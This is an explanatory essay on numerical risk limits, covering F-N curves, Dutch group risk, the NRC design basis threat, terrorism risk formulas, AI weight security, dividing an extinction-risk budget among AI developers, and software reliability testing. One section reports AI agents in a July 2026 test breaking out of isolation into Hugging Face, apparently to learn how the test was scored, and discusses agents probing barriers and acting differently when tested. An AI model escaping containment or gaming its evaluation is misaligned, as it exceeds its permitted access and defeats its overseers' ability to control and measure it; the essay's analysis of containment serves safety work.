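Supporters of giving large accidents extra weight argue that one accident with 1,000 deaths does more harm than 1,000 accidents with one death each. The single large accident may kill a town's doctors, teachers and employers together, leaving the community less able to function. It can also shock a whole country, while many small accidents pass almost unnoticed. The NRC made a related argument that core damage accidents could destroy confidence in nuclear power even if they killed nobody.

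The argument against giving extra weight to large accidents is that each victim loses as much whether she dies alone or with a thousand others. Extra weight can also lead to more deaths. Under the ACRS's exponent, a regulator who could fund only one of two measures would prevent a single accident with 100 deaths rather than 200 accidents with one death each. That choice lets 100 more people die, and it is justified only if the social disruption from the large accident would do enough harm to outweigh those deaths.

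The number of deaths is also a crude measure of disruption. A fire that kills 50 tourists from 20 countries may disrupt a town less than one that kills five people and destroys the town's only hospital. Switzerland's criterion partly addresses this by covering injuries, pollution and property damage as well as deaths. Measuring such harms directly seems better than using a larger exponent for deaths, although HSE says there is no agreed way to weigh, for example, a child's death against an old person's.

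### Inconsistent judgments

Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that these lines, whatever their slope, can give unreasonable and inconsistent answers.

The test gives these unreasonable answers because it depends only on the point where the curve comes closest to the line or rises furthest above it. Suppose one plant has only one possible accident, which would kill 100 people and is expected once in 9,000 years. The plant causes an expected 0.011 deaths a year and fails the British test, because the line allows such an accident only once in 10,000 years. Another plant can have accidents that kill 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 people, and its curve touches the line at all four points. It passes, although it causes an expected 0.037 deaths a year, more than three times as many.

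The charge of inconsistency rests on what happens when a regulator combines two systems. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give an example in which each system must stay within F = 1/N:

1. One system has an accident that kills ten people once every ten years. It is exactly at its limit.
2. The other has an accident that kills 100 people once every 100 years. It is also exactly at its limit.
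3. Together they should be allowed twice as much, or 2/N. For accidents with ten or more deaths, that is 0.2 a year.
4. Their actual frequency is 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11 a year, and their curve never rises above 55 per cent of the limit.

Two systems that are each only just tolerable become comfortably tolerable when judged as a pair, although nobody is any safer. If a regulator instead applied the original limit of 1/N to the pair, the pair would fail, since 0.11 is more than 0.1. For the same reason, two airlines could change whether their risks count as tolerable by transferring routes from one to the other.

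Until 2004, a provision in Dutch rules discouraged companies from splitting a site on paper to gain a second allowance. Each new company counted as a neighbour endangered by the other, so one would probably have had to close.

Evans and Verlander recommend minimising the average harm from accidents instead. Harm does not have to mean the number of deaths, so a regulator could follow their advice and still give large accidents extra weight. Their argument is a sound reason not to use the lines as a decision rule, but it does not settle whether large accidents should get extra weight. Regulators can still use the lines to notice when a site is far more dangerous than others of its kind.

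### How the Dutch used their criterion

*Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de Omgevingswet*, from the Dutch national public safety institute (NIPV), describes the country's line for societal risk, known there as group risk, as an orienting value. It was never a firm limit, so a local authority could exceed it, but the authority had to justify any change in group risk when it approved a building plan or a permit.

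An official evaluation, Ministerie van VROM's *Evaluatie Verantwoordingsplicht Groepsrisico* (2010), found that the results were poor. Local group risk had not fallen and had probably risen. Officials often lacked the knowledge to check a risk calculation, elected politicians rarely took part, and most decisions showed no sign that anyone had deliberately weighed the risk. Projects often went ahead anyway. Some authorities justified plans they considered unsafe on the grounds that the railway already ran through the city centre.

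Nobody tracked group risk nationally, so the evaluation cannot show whether it would have risen even more without the duty to justify it. The evaluation also covered only cases in which authorities had applied the duty, so it left out projects the authorities had already dropped as too dangerous. Another ministry report, Ministerie van VROM's *Groepsrisico chemie sterk afgenomen*, found that group risk at chemical plants had fallen sharply.

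One explanation in the evaluation is that group risk got less attention than subjects on which the law gave a definite yes or no. Group risk had only an orienting value, which was too easy to set aside. Government advisers also found group risk hard for administrators to use and for many people to understand, partly because it is shown as an F-N curve rather than as a single number or a contour on a map.

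The Netherlands has since made the system less technical. Its new Environment Act replaces the group risk test with mapped areas where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could endanger people, according to NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*. Local authorities still have to weigh the danger and justify their decisions. In February 2024 the province of South Holland still required a calculation for developments that might exceed the old line, known as the orienting value (*Handreiking externe veiligheid artikel 7.18*, 2024).

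### Extending the line to eight billion deaths

Nothing in the formula prevents anyone from applying it to human extinction. Starting from the British point, the calculation is:

- With a slope of minus one: 1/5,000 × (50 ÷ 8 billion) = 1.25 × 10⁻¹² a year, or about one in a trillion.
- With a slope of minus two: 1/5,000 × (50 ÷ 8 billion)² = 8 × 10⁻²¹ a year, or about 10⁻²⁰.

The second figure is 160 million times smaller than the first, a difference of about eight orders of magnitude. Adding the ACRS's exponent and the Dutch criterion shows how quickly the answers separate:

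| Line | Limit for 1,000 deaths, per year | Limit for 8 billion deaths, per year |
|---|---|---|
| British point, slope of minus 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² |
| British point, slope of minus 1.2 | 1 in 180,000 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| British point, slope of minus 2 | 1 in 2 million | 8 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Dutch line | 1 in a billion | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ |

The British graph ends at 1,000 deaths, where changing the slope from minus one to minus two makes the limit 20 times stricter. Engineers could reasonably disagree about a factor of 20. But eight billion deaths is eight million times the graph's maximum, and a limit extended that far would depend almost entirely on the slope, which nobody chose with extinction in mind.

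The arguments for the slope also do not apply to extinction, because social disruption and lost trust are harms to survivors. A slope of minus one treats extinction as exactly eight billion times as bad as one death, which leaves out every later generation. Whether and how to value that loss is a separate question. The starting point does not apply either, because the ministers who tolerated the risk at Canvey Island were not deciding what risk to accept for everyone on Earth.

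No developer could show that it meets even the most lenient figure in the table, a yearly chance of 1.25 × 10⁻¹². That is an average of one event in 800 billion years, nearly 60 times the age of the universe. A cut-off like Hong Kong's would avoid the extrapolation, but if a regulator applied it literally to extinction, a developer would have to prove that the chance was zero.

Ignoring societal risk would be worse, because limits on individual risk are far too weak for extinction. HSE's threshold for broadly acceptable individual risk, one in a million a year, is about 800,000 times the extinction risk that the extended British line would allow. But an F-N line drawn for chemical plants cannot be used to set the right limit either.

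## Security rules without probabilities: the design basis threat

An F-N curve needs a frequency for every accident on it, and nobody has a reliable one for a terrorist attack. For that reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission left the risks of sabotage and nuclear theft out of its trial safety goals in 1983, though it said it still intended to do everything necessary to keep them very low. In 1984 the agency also declined to assess the risk of sabotage in an environmental review of the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, saying that existing methods could not estimate it. A local group went to court, and the Third Circuit (1989), a federal appeals court, sided with the agency on this point because the group had not produced enough evidence for its claim.

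The NRC instead requires plants to be able to defeat a specified attacker. It calls the specification a design basis threat and has had one in its regulations since 1979.

### What the attackers can do

The current rule, eCFR's *Purpose and scope*, gives the attackers these abilities:

- They have military training, are willing to kill or be killed, and know which equipment to attack.
- They can attack as one group or several, through one entry point or many.
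- An insider may give them information, disable alarms or join the fighting.
- They carry silenced automatic weapons, explosives and incapacitating agents.
- They can also use a vehicle bomb, on land or water, or a cyberattack.

A second threat, worded almost identically, covers the theft of material that could be used in nuclear weapons.

The public text doesn't give the number of attackers or the size of the bomb. NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) explains that these details are in restricted documents, which are based largely on intelligence and which the agency can update without changing the rule. The Commission makes the final decision after reviewing threats with the intelligence services and the police. In 2005 Congress told it to consider twelve factors, including suicide attacks and large coordinated teams, but did not require it to adopt any of them.

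Some members of the public wanted plants to prepare for at least 19 attackers, the number in the attacks of 11 September 2001. The NRC replied that one official report had counted those attacks as four separate hijackings, which would mean about five attackers each, while the FBI had counted them as one act by four teams. The agency considered both views in a statistical analysis of how large an attacking force to assume, so past attacks influenced the rule even though it contains no probabilities.

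### Mock attacks

The NRC has tested plants with mock attacks since 1991. Its *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* describes how they work. Inspectors study earlier reports and hold table-top drills to find possible weaknesses, then plan commando-style raids. A specially trained force carries out the raids while the plant's guards try to keep it away from key equipment. A second set of guards protects the plant from real attackers. Advisers from US Special Operations Command help judge both sides.

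These exercises are good at finding specific weaknesses, but they can't measure how often the guards would win. Guards who would lose one raid in five still have a 51 per cent chance of winning three in a row, and with one inspection every three years and only one raid per inspection, three raids could take nine years. The operator also gets advance notice of the raid, which real attackers would not give.

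In April 2026 the Commission voted to let operators run the exercises themselves after 2028, with the NRC observing. An NRC official told Nuclear News that the agency would still choose the target inside the plant (*NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026). The NRC will also approve the scenarios, according to its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). But it is dropping result labels such as "effective" and "ineffective" because it thinks they encourage both sides to focus on winning instead of learning. This may make the exercises more useful to the guards, but it removes the closest thing the system has to a pass mark.

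A broader proposal, NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), followed in June. It would remove the minimum of ten armed responders per site and let a plant rely entirely on the police if the Commission approves in advance. Operators could also aim to prevent a radiation release above a set dose, rather than serious core damage. The NRC expects net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years.

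Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) calls this a way to save reactor owners money. In UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), he objects that guards would no longer have to prevent attacks that cause larger radioactive releases than the Three Mile Island accident did. The NRC says existing plants would meet the new aim by continuing to prevent core damage, but this doesn't fully answer his objection, because the proposal would also let them choose the weaker aim. The public comment period closed on 27 July.

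### Where the operator's duty ends

Under the NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), a nuclear plant needs no special protection against attacks by an enemy of the country, "whether a foreign government or other person". The design basis threat sets a more practical boundary between the attacks a plant's owner must defend against and those the government must deal with. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* describes it as the most severe attack that a plant's security force must be able to repel.

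The NRC left air attacks out of the design basis threat because it thought others were better placed to stop them, not because it thought them too unlikely. A citizens' group, the Committee to Bridge the Gap, had asked it to require shields around reactors that could withstand a jumbo jet. When it proposed the 2007 rule, the Commission thought stronger airport and airline security would provide better protection, and the rule still does not include air attacks.

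### Why attack frequencies resist estimation

An attacker may choose a target because its backup is weak, whereas a weak backup doesn't make a pump fail more often. Suppose a site has three entrances, where an attack would succeed 10, 20 and 60 per cent of the time. If attackers chose at random, they would succeed 30 per cent of the time. Attackers who know the site will use the third entrance and succeed 60 per cent of the time.

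Suppose the owner strengthens the third entrance, so that an attack there succeeds only 5 per cent of the time. The attackers move to the second entrance, where they still succeed 20 per cent of the time. They might instead move to a different site, which would make the owner safer but not necessarily the country.

Attack records are also sparse. If 60 sites went 50 years without an armed assault, the true frequency could still be as high as one per 1,000 site-years at 95 per cent confidence. That limit assumes a constant rate, but a new terrorist group or a war could change it within months. The record can't show whether good defences deterred attacks or nobody was planning any.

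### Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence

After 2001, US agencies often calculated the risk of terrorism as threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the likelihood of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds, and consequence is the resulting harm. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008) criticised this formula in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*. One of his objections is that the three factors are correlated, which an invented example can show:

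1. Half of a country's sites are well guarded, so an attack on one succeeds one time in ten. At the other half, it succeeds nine times in ten.
2. Attackers strike each poorly guarded site once in 50 years on average and leave the others alone.
3. The average threat is one attack per 100 site-years and the average vulnerability is one half, so the formula predicts one successful attack per 200 site-years.
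4. The true figure is 1/2 × 1/50 × 9/10 = 0.009, or one per 111 site-years.

The formula misses almost half the successful attacks because the attackers prefer weak sites. An analyst could fix this example by doing the calculation separately for each group, but would need to redo the threat estimate whenever a site changed its defences. Cox also argued that scores from the formula cannot show how best to divide a security budget. He preferred models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each defence and chooses the defence that leaves the attacker worst off.

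The National Research Council, an arm of the US National Academies, reached a similar conclusion in its 2010 *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis*. It thought that dividing risk into the three factors was sound, but that multiplying them was inadequate for terrorism because each factor can depend on the others. The formula suits natural disasters better, since building a sea wall does not affect where a hurricane strikes.

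### The case for estimating probability anyway

A security rule that states no probabilities still depends on a judgment about them. A regulator who requires guards to defeat 10 attackers but not 50 has decided either that 50 are too unlikely or that the government would stop them. The public can't easily challenge that decision if the number is secret and nobody has stated a likelihood. Similarly, in announcing its June proposal, NRC (2026) says that the new rules would focus on "credible risks". Deciding which risks are credible requires some view of how likely an attack is, but the announcement doesn't give a threshold.

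The other reason is that without any estimate of likelihood, an agency cannot tell whether another $10 million would save more lives if spent on guards or on safer roads. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart argued in 2011 that American security spending had not been tested this way. They calculated that the increase since 2001 would be worthwhile only if it stopped more than four car bombings a day like the one attempted in New York's Times Square. The result depends on what they assumed an attack would cost, and a single nuclear or biological attack could cost far more. But their method requires defenders of the spending to say how many attacks they think it prevents.

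### Calculating risk given an attack

Engineers can avoid much of the dispute by assuming that an attack happens and calculating the chance that it succeeds. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, developed a widely used version of this method. Suppose guards reach the attackers in time in 90 per cent of attacks and win 80 per cent of the fights that follow. They stop 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of attacks, and the other 28 per cent succeed.

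The owner can then work out how likely an attack would need to be to justify better defences:

- An upgrade costs $5 million a year and reduces the attackers' chance of success from 28 to 10 per cent.
- A successful attack would do $10 billion of damage, so the upgrade saves an average of 0.18 × $10 billion = $1.8 billion per attack.
- The upgrade pays for itself if attacks happen more often than once in 360 years, since $5 million ÷ $1.8 billion = 1/360.

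Officials who disagree about the exact frequency may still agree on whether it is above or below one in 360. The calculation works less well when the upgrade only moves the attack elsewhere.

The NRC's June proposal includes a simpler test of this kind. The operator assumes the design basis attackers arrive, then looks for any combination of equipment they could destroy to cause a release above the dose limit. If no such combination exists, even without guards or operators to intervene, the plant is exempt from most of the physical security rule. The NRC is also making more use of risk calculations in security generally. *Navigating Nuclear* (Campbell, 2026), a lawyer's commentary on the agency's new optional licensing rules, finds that the rules make probabilistic risk assessment central to security planning.

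### Criminals, states and stolen AI models

A frontier AI developer could write a design basis threat for misuse. It might specify one person with a biology degree, $50,000 and six months, and require that the model's safeguards keep this person from getting useful help with a weapon. Outside testers would act as the mock attack force. This would be more precise than a policy against "meaningful uplift", and nobody would have to estimate how many such people exist.

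A nuclear plant rarely if ever faces an armed assault, but a public AI model may face thousands of attempted misuses, and a method that defeats its safeguards can spread online within hours. Its developer therefore needs to know how many people will try to misuse the model as well as whether one person would succeed. For common crimes such as fraud, the developer can count attempts and realistically estimate their frequency. Very few people attempt biological attacks, so for those it is better to start with a specified attacker.

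Theft is closer to the nuclear case. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) proposed five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the research organisation RAND. Each level should withstand a stronger kind of attacker:

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
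|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic professional | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by such an agency | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Like the design basis threat, the levels describe attackers without giving the probability of an attack. They are more open, since anyone can read the size and budget of each attacker. But they are a proposal, and a company that adopts them voluntarily can choose its own level, whereas the Commission decides what threat a nuclear operator must defend against.

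An AI regulator could not simply copy the 1967 rule on enemies of the state. Foreign governments are among the most likely thieves of model weights and the hardest to stop, so exempting developers from defending against them would remove much of the protection. Yet a private company probably can't reach level 5 alone, and according to the RAND report, it would need help from national security agencies. The regulator would therefore have to specify which attackers the company must stop and which the government will handle. Preventing theft also matters more than responding quickly afterwards, because the thief may have made more copies of the weights and no one could be confident of recovering them all.

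### AI agents that act against instructions

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) went beyond a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which investigated, reported in August that hundreds of agents took part, although they were supposed to be isolated. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

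Engineers could class this as an equipment failure, because no human attacker was involved and the behaviour came from how the company had built and run its own system. The advantage of this view is that a developer can measure the failure rate by repeating a test. If agents break out in three of 1,000 runs, the developer has a measured rate for those conditions, which no regulator has for terrorists. But unlike a faulty pump, an agent can search for a way around a barrier, and it may behave differently if it detects that it is in a test. Hundreds of copies of one model also share the same flaws, so their failures are not independent.

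A disloyal employee is a closer comparison, because an agent inside a company's systems may already have passwords, knowledge of the network and permission to run programs, much like the insider in the NRC's rule who disables the alarms. Nuclear operators check employees' criminal records and watch for changes in behaviour. An AI agent has no comparable life history to check, though its developer can record everything it does. The developer should also plan for many insiders acting together.

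A sensible rule would use both views. Engineers should design the containment on the assumption that the agents will try every route their abilities allow, and have testers attack it on the same assumption. Measured breakout rates can help the developer decide how much monitoring it needs, but a low rate should not justify weaker containment. The developer would also need to update the specification for each more capable model, as the NRC revises its design basis threat when attackers' abilities change. The developer built the strongest attackers and can decide whether to run them, so it could not leave them to the government.

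## Risk per unit and risk across a whole industry

Most of the targets described so far apply to a single unit, such as a reactor, a flight hour or a chemical site. They don't limit the number of units, so an industry can meet its target for every unit and still have more accidents each year as it grows.

The Atomic Industrial Forum justified a core damage frequency target of one in 10,000 per reactor per year by the size of the fleet it expected. About 440 power reactors operate worldwide. If each exactly met that target, the world would average 440 × 1/10,000 = 0.044 core damage accidents a year, or one about every 23 years. With 1,000 reactors, the same target would allow one every ten years.

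Airlines operate roughly 40 million flights a year, or 80 million flight hours if the average flight lasts two hours. If each aircraft had 100 catastrophic failure conditions, each with a probability of exactly one in a billion per hour, system faults would cause 10⁻⁹ × 100 × 80 million = 8 crashes a year. The same standard allowed one crash a year when the world flew 10 million hours a year. In practice, system faults cause far fewer crashes than this.

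The total risk across an industry matters little to an individual passenger, because the risk of each flight stays the same however many other people fly. It does matter to an industry that one bad accident could shut down, and to everyone if a single accident could kill people anywhere.

### The chance of at least one accident

If each of n independent trials has a probability p of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 440 reactors, each with a one in 10,000 chance of an accident per year, this comes to 4.3 per cent in a single year. Over 23 years, or 10,120 reactor-years, it comes to 64 per cent. The average is about one accident every 23 years, but there is a 36 per cent chance of having none in that time.

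The formula fails when accidents share a cause. In March 2011, a single tsunami led to meltdowns in three of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. If 100 plants each have a 1 per cent chance of an accident over their lifetimes, and the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. If the accidents all depend on the same hidden flaw, the chance is 1 per cent, but all 100 plants would then have one. The expected number of accidents is one in both cases.

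A shared cause can therefore make a first accident less likely but much worse. However the units' failures depend on one another, the chance of at least one accident cannot exceed n × p. A regulator who sets each unit's limit by dividing the total limit by the number of units will therefore always keep that chance within the total limit, provided that each unit's estimate is right and includes the risk from other units.

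Trials also stop being independent when people learn from them. After Three Mile Island, American plants changed their equipment and training, so later reactor-years were not repeats of earlier ones. Such learning would be impossible after an accident that caused human extinction.

### Attempts to limit the total

Some nuclear regulators count risk per site, which is a step towards counting it across the whole industry. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026), a survey of national criteria, shows that practice varies. Britain calculates a neighbour's risk of death and the risk of an accident that kills 100 people for the whole site, so an operator that adds a second reactor has to fit both reactors within the same targets. South Korea calculates the risk of death for each reactor separately. If a site had eight reactors, each exactly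 at the Korean figure for early death of 5 in 10 million a year, a neighbour would bear a total risk of 4 in a million a year.

Regulators often count the rarest and worst accidents per reactor. *Review of Probabilistic Acceptance Criteria and their Relation to Radiological Acceptance Criteria* (Hellström, 2024) reports that several countries apply their radiation limits for fairly frequent events to the whole site, but apply the limits for rarer events to each reactor or facility. Sweden's limit on large releases from existing plants applies to each accident scenario separately. Finland instead adds up the frequencies of all scenarios that would release more than a set amount of caesium-137 and requires the total to stay below 5 in 10 million per reactor-year. Hellström, who works for the Swedish regulator, lists plants with several small reactors among the issues that new designs raise.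 Twelve small reactors, each with a core damage frequency of one in 100,000 a year, have a combined frequency above one in 10,000 a year.

A limit on each site still doesn't control the number of sites. The US Commission came closer to a national limit in its 1986 policy statement, which NRC quotes. It aimed for reasonable assurance that no American plant would ever have such an accident. It gave no number, and the agency's benchmark of one in 10,000 a year for each reactor is too weak to meet that aim. At that level, a fleet of 100 reactors would have a 33 per cent chance of at least one accident in 40 years. To bring the chance down to 5 per cent, each reactor would need a frequency of about 1.3 in 100,000 a year.

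Regulators can also tighten the target for each unit as an industry grows. Gordon and colleagues find that Hungary, China, South Korea and several other countries set a core damage figure of one in 10,000 for existing reactors and one in 100,000 for new ones. A country could then replace each old reactor with ten new ones without expecting more accidents. In aviation, a White House commission recommended in 1997 that the United States cut its fatal accident rate by 80 per cent within ten years. Boeing had projected that, at the existing rate, traffic growth would lead to an airliner crash somewhere in the world almost every week by 2015. But the commission's goal was still a rate, and if traffic grows by 4 per cent a year, the accident rate has to halve about every 18 years to keep the number of crashes constant.

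Some criteria add up the risk to a whole population, but these usually still apply per unit of activity. The US rule for commercial space launches limits the expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the public to 0.0001 per launch. At that limit, ten launches a year would add up to 0.001 expected casualties, and 200 would add up to 0.02. The Atomic Industrial Forum's proposed limit of 0.1 deaths a year per 1,000 megawatts worked the same way. A limit per unit is reasonable when the benefits grow with the activity, since a country with twice as much electricity may accept twice the expected deaths. This argument is much weaker for a disaster that would also end the benefits.

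### Choosing a unit for AI

A limit per model would be the easiest to check, because developers already have to decide whether each model is ready. But it is hard to say what counts as one model. Developers sell the same system in several sizes and update it every few months, so a company could get a new risk allowance by renaming an update, or avoid a new assessment by calling a new model an update. A model that a billion people use for three years would also get the same allowance as one that a few thousand people use for a month.

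A limit per developer per year would avoid most of these problems. It could also cover what a company does with a model before selling it. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in a company's own test, which a limit on public use would not have covered. But the total permitted risk would grow with each new developer, and a company could double its allowance by splitting itself in two.

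The nearest AI equivalent to a limit per flight hour is a limit per use, such as per million requests. It would suit frequent, limited harms like fraud, because developers can count the cases and the benefits grow with use. It would work poorly for extinction, because it would allow a higher total chance of extinction as AI use grows, and people have no reason to accept that.

A limit on extinction risk matches the harm only if it covers the whole industry over a fixed period, because the harm would be the same whichever company caused it. But no developer can tell from its own figures whether the industry is within the limit, so somebody has to divide the total allowed risk among companies.

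### Dividing a total among developers

Suppose governments agreed that all frontier AI together may pose at most a one in 10,000 chance of human extinction over a century. The number is only for illustration. If five developers each release four models a year, the shares are:

- Models in a century: 5 × 4 × 100 = 2,000.
- Allowance for each model: 1/10,000 ÷ 2,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸, or 5 in 100 million.

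Even so, a total of one in a million a year is lenient. HSE treats that level as broadly acceptable for one person's risk of death, but here the risk is that everyone dies at once.

The allowance has to cover everything that could go wrong over the model's whole working life, including after someone steals it. In 1985 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the principle that no single major issue or accident should account for more than about 10 per cent of a safety objective. Under that principle, the risk from each route to disaster would be limited to 5 in a billion per model.

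If the number of developers doubled, each developer's allowance would have to fall to 2.5 in 100 million, or the total would rise to 2 in 10,000. Lowering the allowance would require existing companies to become twice as safe because of their new competitors, which would give them a reason to lobby against new entrants. The regulator could reserve part of the budget for later entrants, but it would have to guess how many companies will exist decades from now.

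Equal shares over a century may also be the wrong division. If the danger is greatest while the technology is new, a regulator might allot half the budget to the first ten years. That would allow a risk of 25 in 100 million for each of the first 200 models, five times the equal share, and about 2.8 in 100 million for each of the remaining 1,800. Setting a budget for a decade and then revising it seems more practical than planning for 2,000 models that nobody can describe.

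AI models resemble each other more than reactors do, since developers use similar methods and data. If many models share a flaw, the true total risk could be well below the sum of the individual risk allowances. A regulator should not rely on this difference as a safety margin, because every developer's risk estimate may have missed the shared flaw.

### Stuart Russell's comparison with nuclear plants

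Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, has compared AI with nuclear power several times. In February 2026 he told an audience in New Delhi that European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million a year (Mint, 2026). He said that some AI companies put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, and that engineers at leading companies had told him 60 or 70 per cent. He concluded that "we're off by a factor of 10 to 50 million".

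That multiple does not follow from those figures. Dividing 10 per cent by one in 10 million gives 1 million, and dividing 70 per cent by it gives 7 million. He had used other figures in the two previous months, in an interview published as Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, and at a conference described by Koch, in *Germansplaining*:

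| Date | Risk he would accept, per year | Estimated risk from AI | His multiple | Multiple from these figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | 10 to 25 per cent | 100,000 to 1 million | 10 million to 250 million |
| January 2026 | 1 in 100 million | About 10 per cent | 10 million | 10 million |
| February 2026 | 1 in 10 million | 10 to 70 per cent | 10 million to 50 million | 1 million to 7 million |

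Only the January arithmetic is correct. The February multiple would be right for an acceptable risk of one in 100 million and an AI risk of 10 to 50 per cent, so Russell may have been thinking of his limit for extinction while talking about reactors. Whitworth quotes the December estimates from AI executives, and at least one estimate was for catastrophic harm, which need not mean extinction.

The nuclear figure is also doubtful. In the survey by Gordon and colleagues, European criteria for core damage run from one in 10,000 to one in a million per reactor-year, and regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical criteria. One in 10 million appears in Europe only as a British objective for accidents that kill 100 people and as a goal that Swedish operators set themselves for large releases. Russell may have been thinking of new reactors, for which Hellström infers that several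 countries disregard events rarer than about one in 10 million a year. But that cut-off only determines which events are analysed, and a plant's total risk of core damage can be much higher.

The larger problem is that the nuclear figure is a yearly rate for one plant, while the AI figure is a single probability for the whole industry over an unstated period. The period matters because someone can expect no catastrophe soon and still fear one later. Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne, who spoke on the same panel, did not expect "doom and gloom in the next five years".

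Suppose the 10 per cent estimate refers to the next 20 years. The multiple then changes as the units are brought into line:

1. Compared with one plant for one year at one in 10 million, AI is 1 million times riskier.
2. Over 20 years, the plant's chance of an accident is 2 in a million, and the multiple falls to 50,000.
3. For all 440 reactors over 20 years, the chance is about one in 1,100, and the multiple falls to about 114.
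4. With a core damage frequency of one in 100,000, a common benchmark in the survey, the chance is 8.4 per cent, and the multiple is about 1.2.

So an AI catastrophe would be about as likely as a core damage accident somewhere in the world. Extinction would still be far worse, since a core damage accident may kill nobody. Russell's argument therefore rests on the severity of the outcome, and comparing frequencies adds very little to it.

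His argument is stronger without the comparison to reactors. In testimony on 2 December 2025, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said people would accept an extinction risk closer to one in 100 million a year, comparable to the natural risk from asteroids and similar dangers. That limit applies to humanity as a whole, so it doesn't depend on the number of plants or companies. Over 20 years it adds up to 2 in 10 million, and a 10 per cent chance of extinction is 500,000 times higher. Even if the executives' estimates were 1,000 times too high, the risk would still be 500 times his limit.

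Critics can reasonably reject the asteroid comparison, because AI may bring large benefits and asteroids bring none. Still, the limit is not especially strict, since it is 8,000 times what the British line for chemical sites would allow if that line were extended to eight billion deaths.

The estimate of AI risk is less reliable than the limit it is compared with. Russell said in the same testimony that it is very difficult to put a reliable percentage on the risk of extinction, partly because nobody understands how these systems work. His multiples therefore compare a limit with guesses, so they cannot establish how much safer AI would have to become.

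A simpler point about consistency still holds. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) argues that almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-10 chance of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. The drug is a poor example because a dying patient might well accept those odds, but that patient can refuse the treatment and risks only their own life. People cannot opt out of an extinction risk. Anyone who believes the executives' estimates needs a reason to accept a level of risk from AI that no regulator accepts from industries that could do far less damage.

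Russell wants developers to demonstrate before deployment that the risk of losing control is below a defined threshold, and he told NDTV that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". This proposal does not depend on his arithmetic. The acceptable level for fraud could be a rate per use or per company, but the level for extinction would have to be a total for all developers together.

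## The evidence behind the numbers

A limit on risk is useful only if somebody can check whether a company meets it. The most direct check is to run the system and count its failures. This works for a limit of one failure in 1,000 hours, but the limits for catastrophic accidents are so low that hardly anyone could run the test for long enough.

### How much testing a small number needs

If a system's true failure rate is f per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−fT). This chance falls to 5 per cent when fT is about 3, so after T hours without a failure an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3/T. Demonstrating aviation's target of one in a billion per hour would therefore take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would take about 340 years, and a single failure during the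 test would raise the total required to about 4.7 billion hours.

Airlines accumulate operating hours much faster than a laboratory can. If every aircraft in the world's fleet had the same part, the fleet would produce the evidence in about 37 years at 80 million flight hours a year, but passengers would bear the risk in the meantime.

Engineers can estimate very low failure rates for hardware by testing parts separately and combining the results, but this doesn't work for design errors in software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a program that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, a single test computer would run for an average of 1.14 million years before the first failure, and 10,000 computers would take 114 years.

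They also checked whether engineers could save time by fixing each bug as it appears and projecting the improvement forward. In one earlier experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. They found testing practical only for a system that rarely has to act and that engineers can test quickly. If such a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take about 16 months.

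Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* by asking what an observer should believe after a test with no failures. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, an observer who knows nothing else about it should give it an even chance of lasting another 1,000. The observer can justifiably believe that it will probably last a million hours only if they more or less believed that before the test.

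Using a good development method gives limited support for a claim that a program is reliable. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable program ten times out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next program will also be reliable enough is 11/12. Aviation's software assurance levels depend on this kind of argument, and companies usually lack even the count of past successes. Littlewood and Strigini argued that nobody could demonstrate ultra-high reliability before software went into use, though they did not consider such software impossible.

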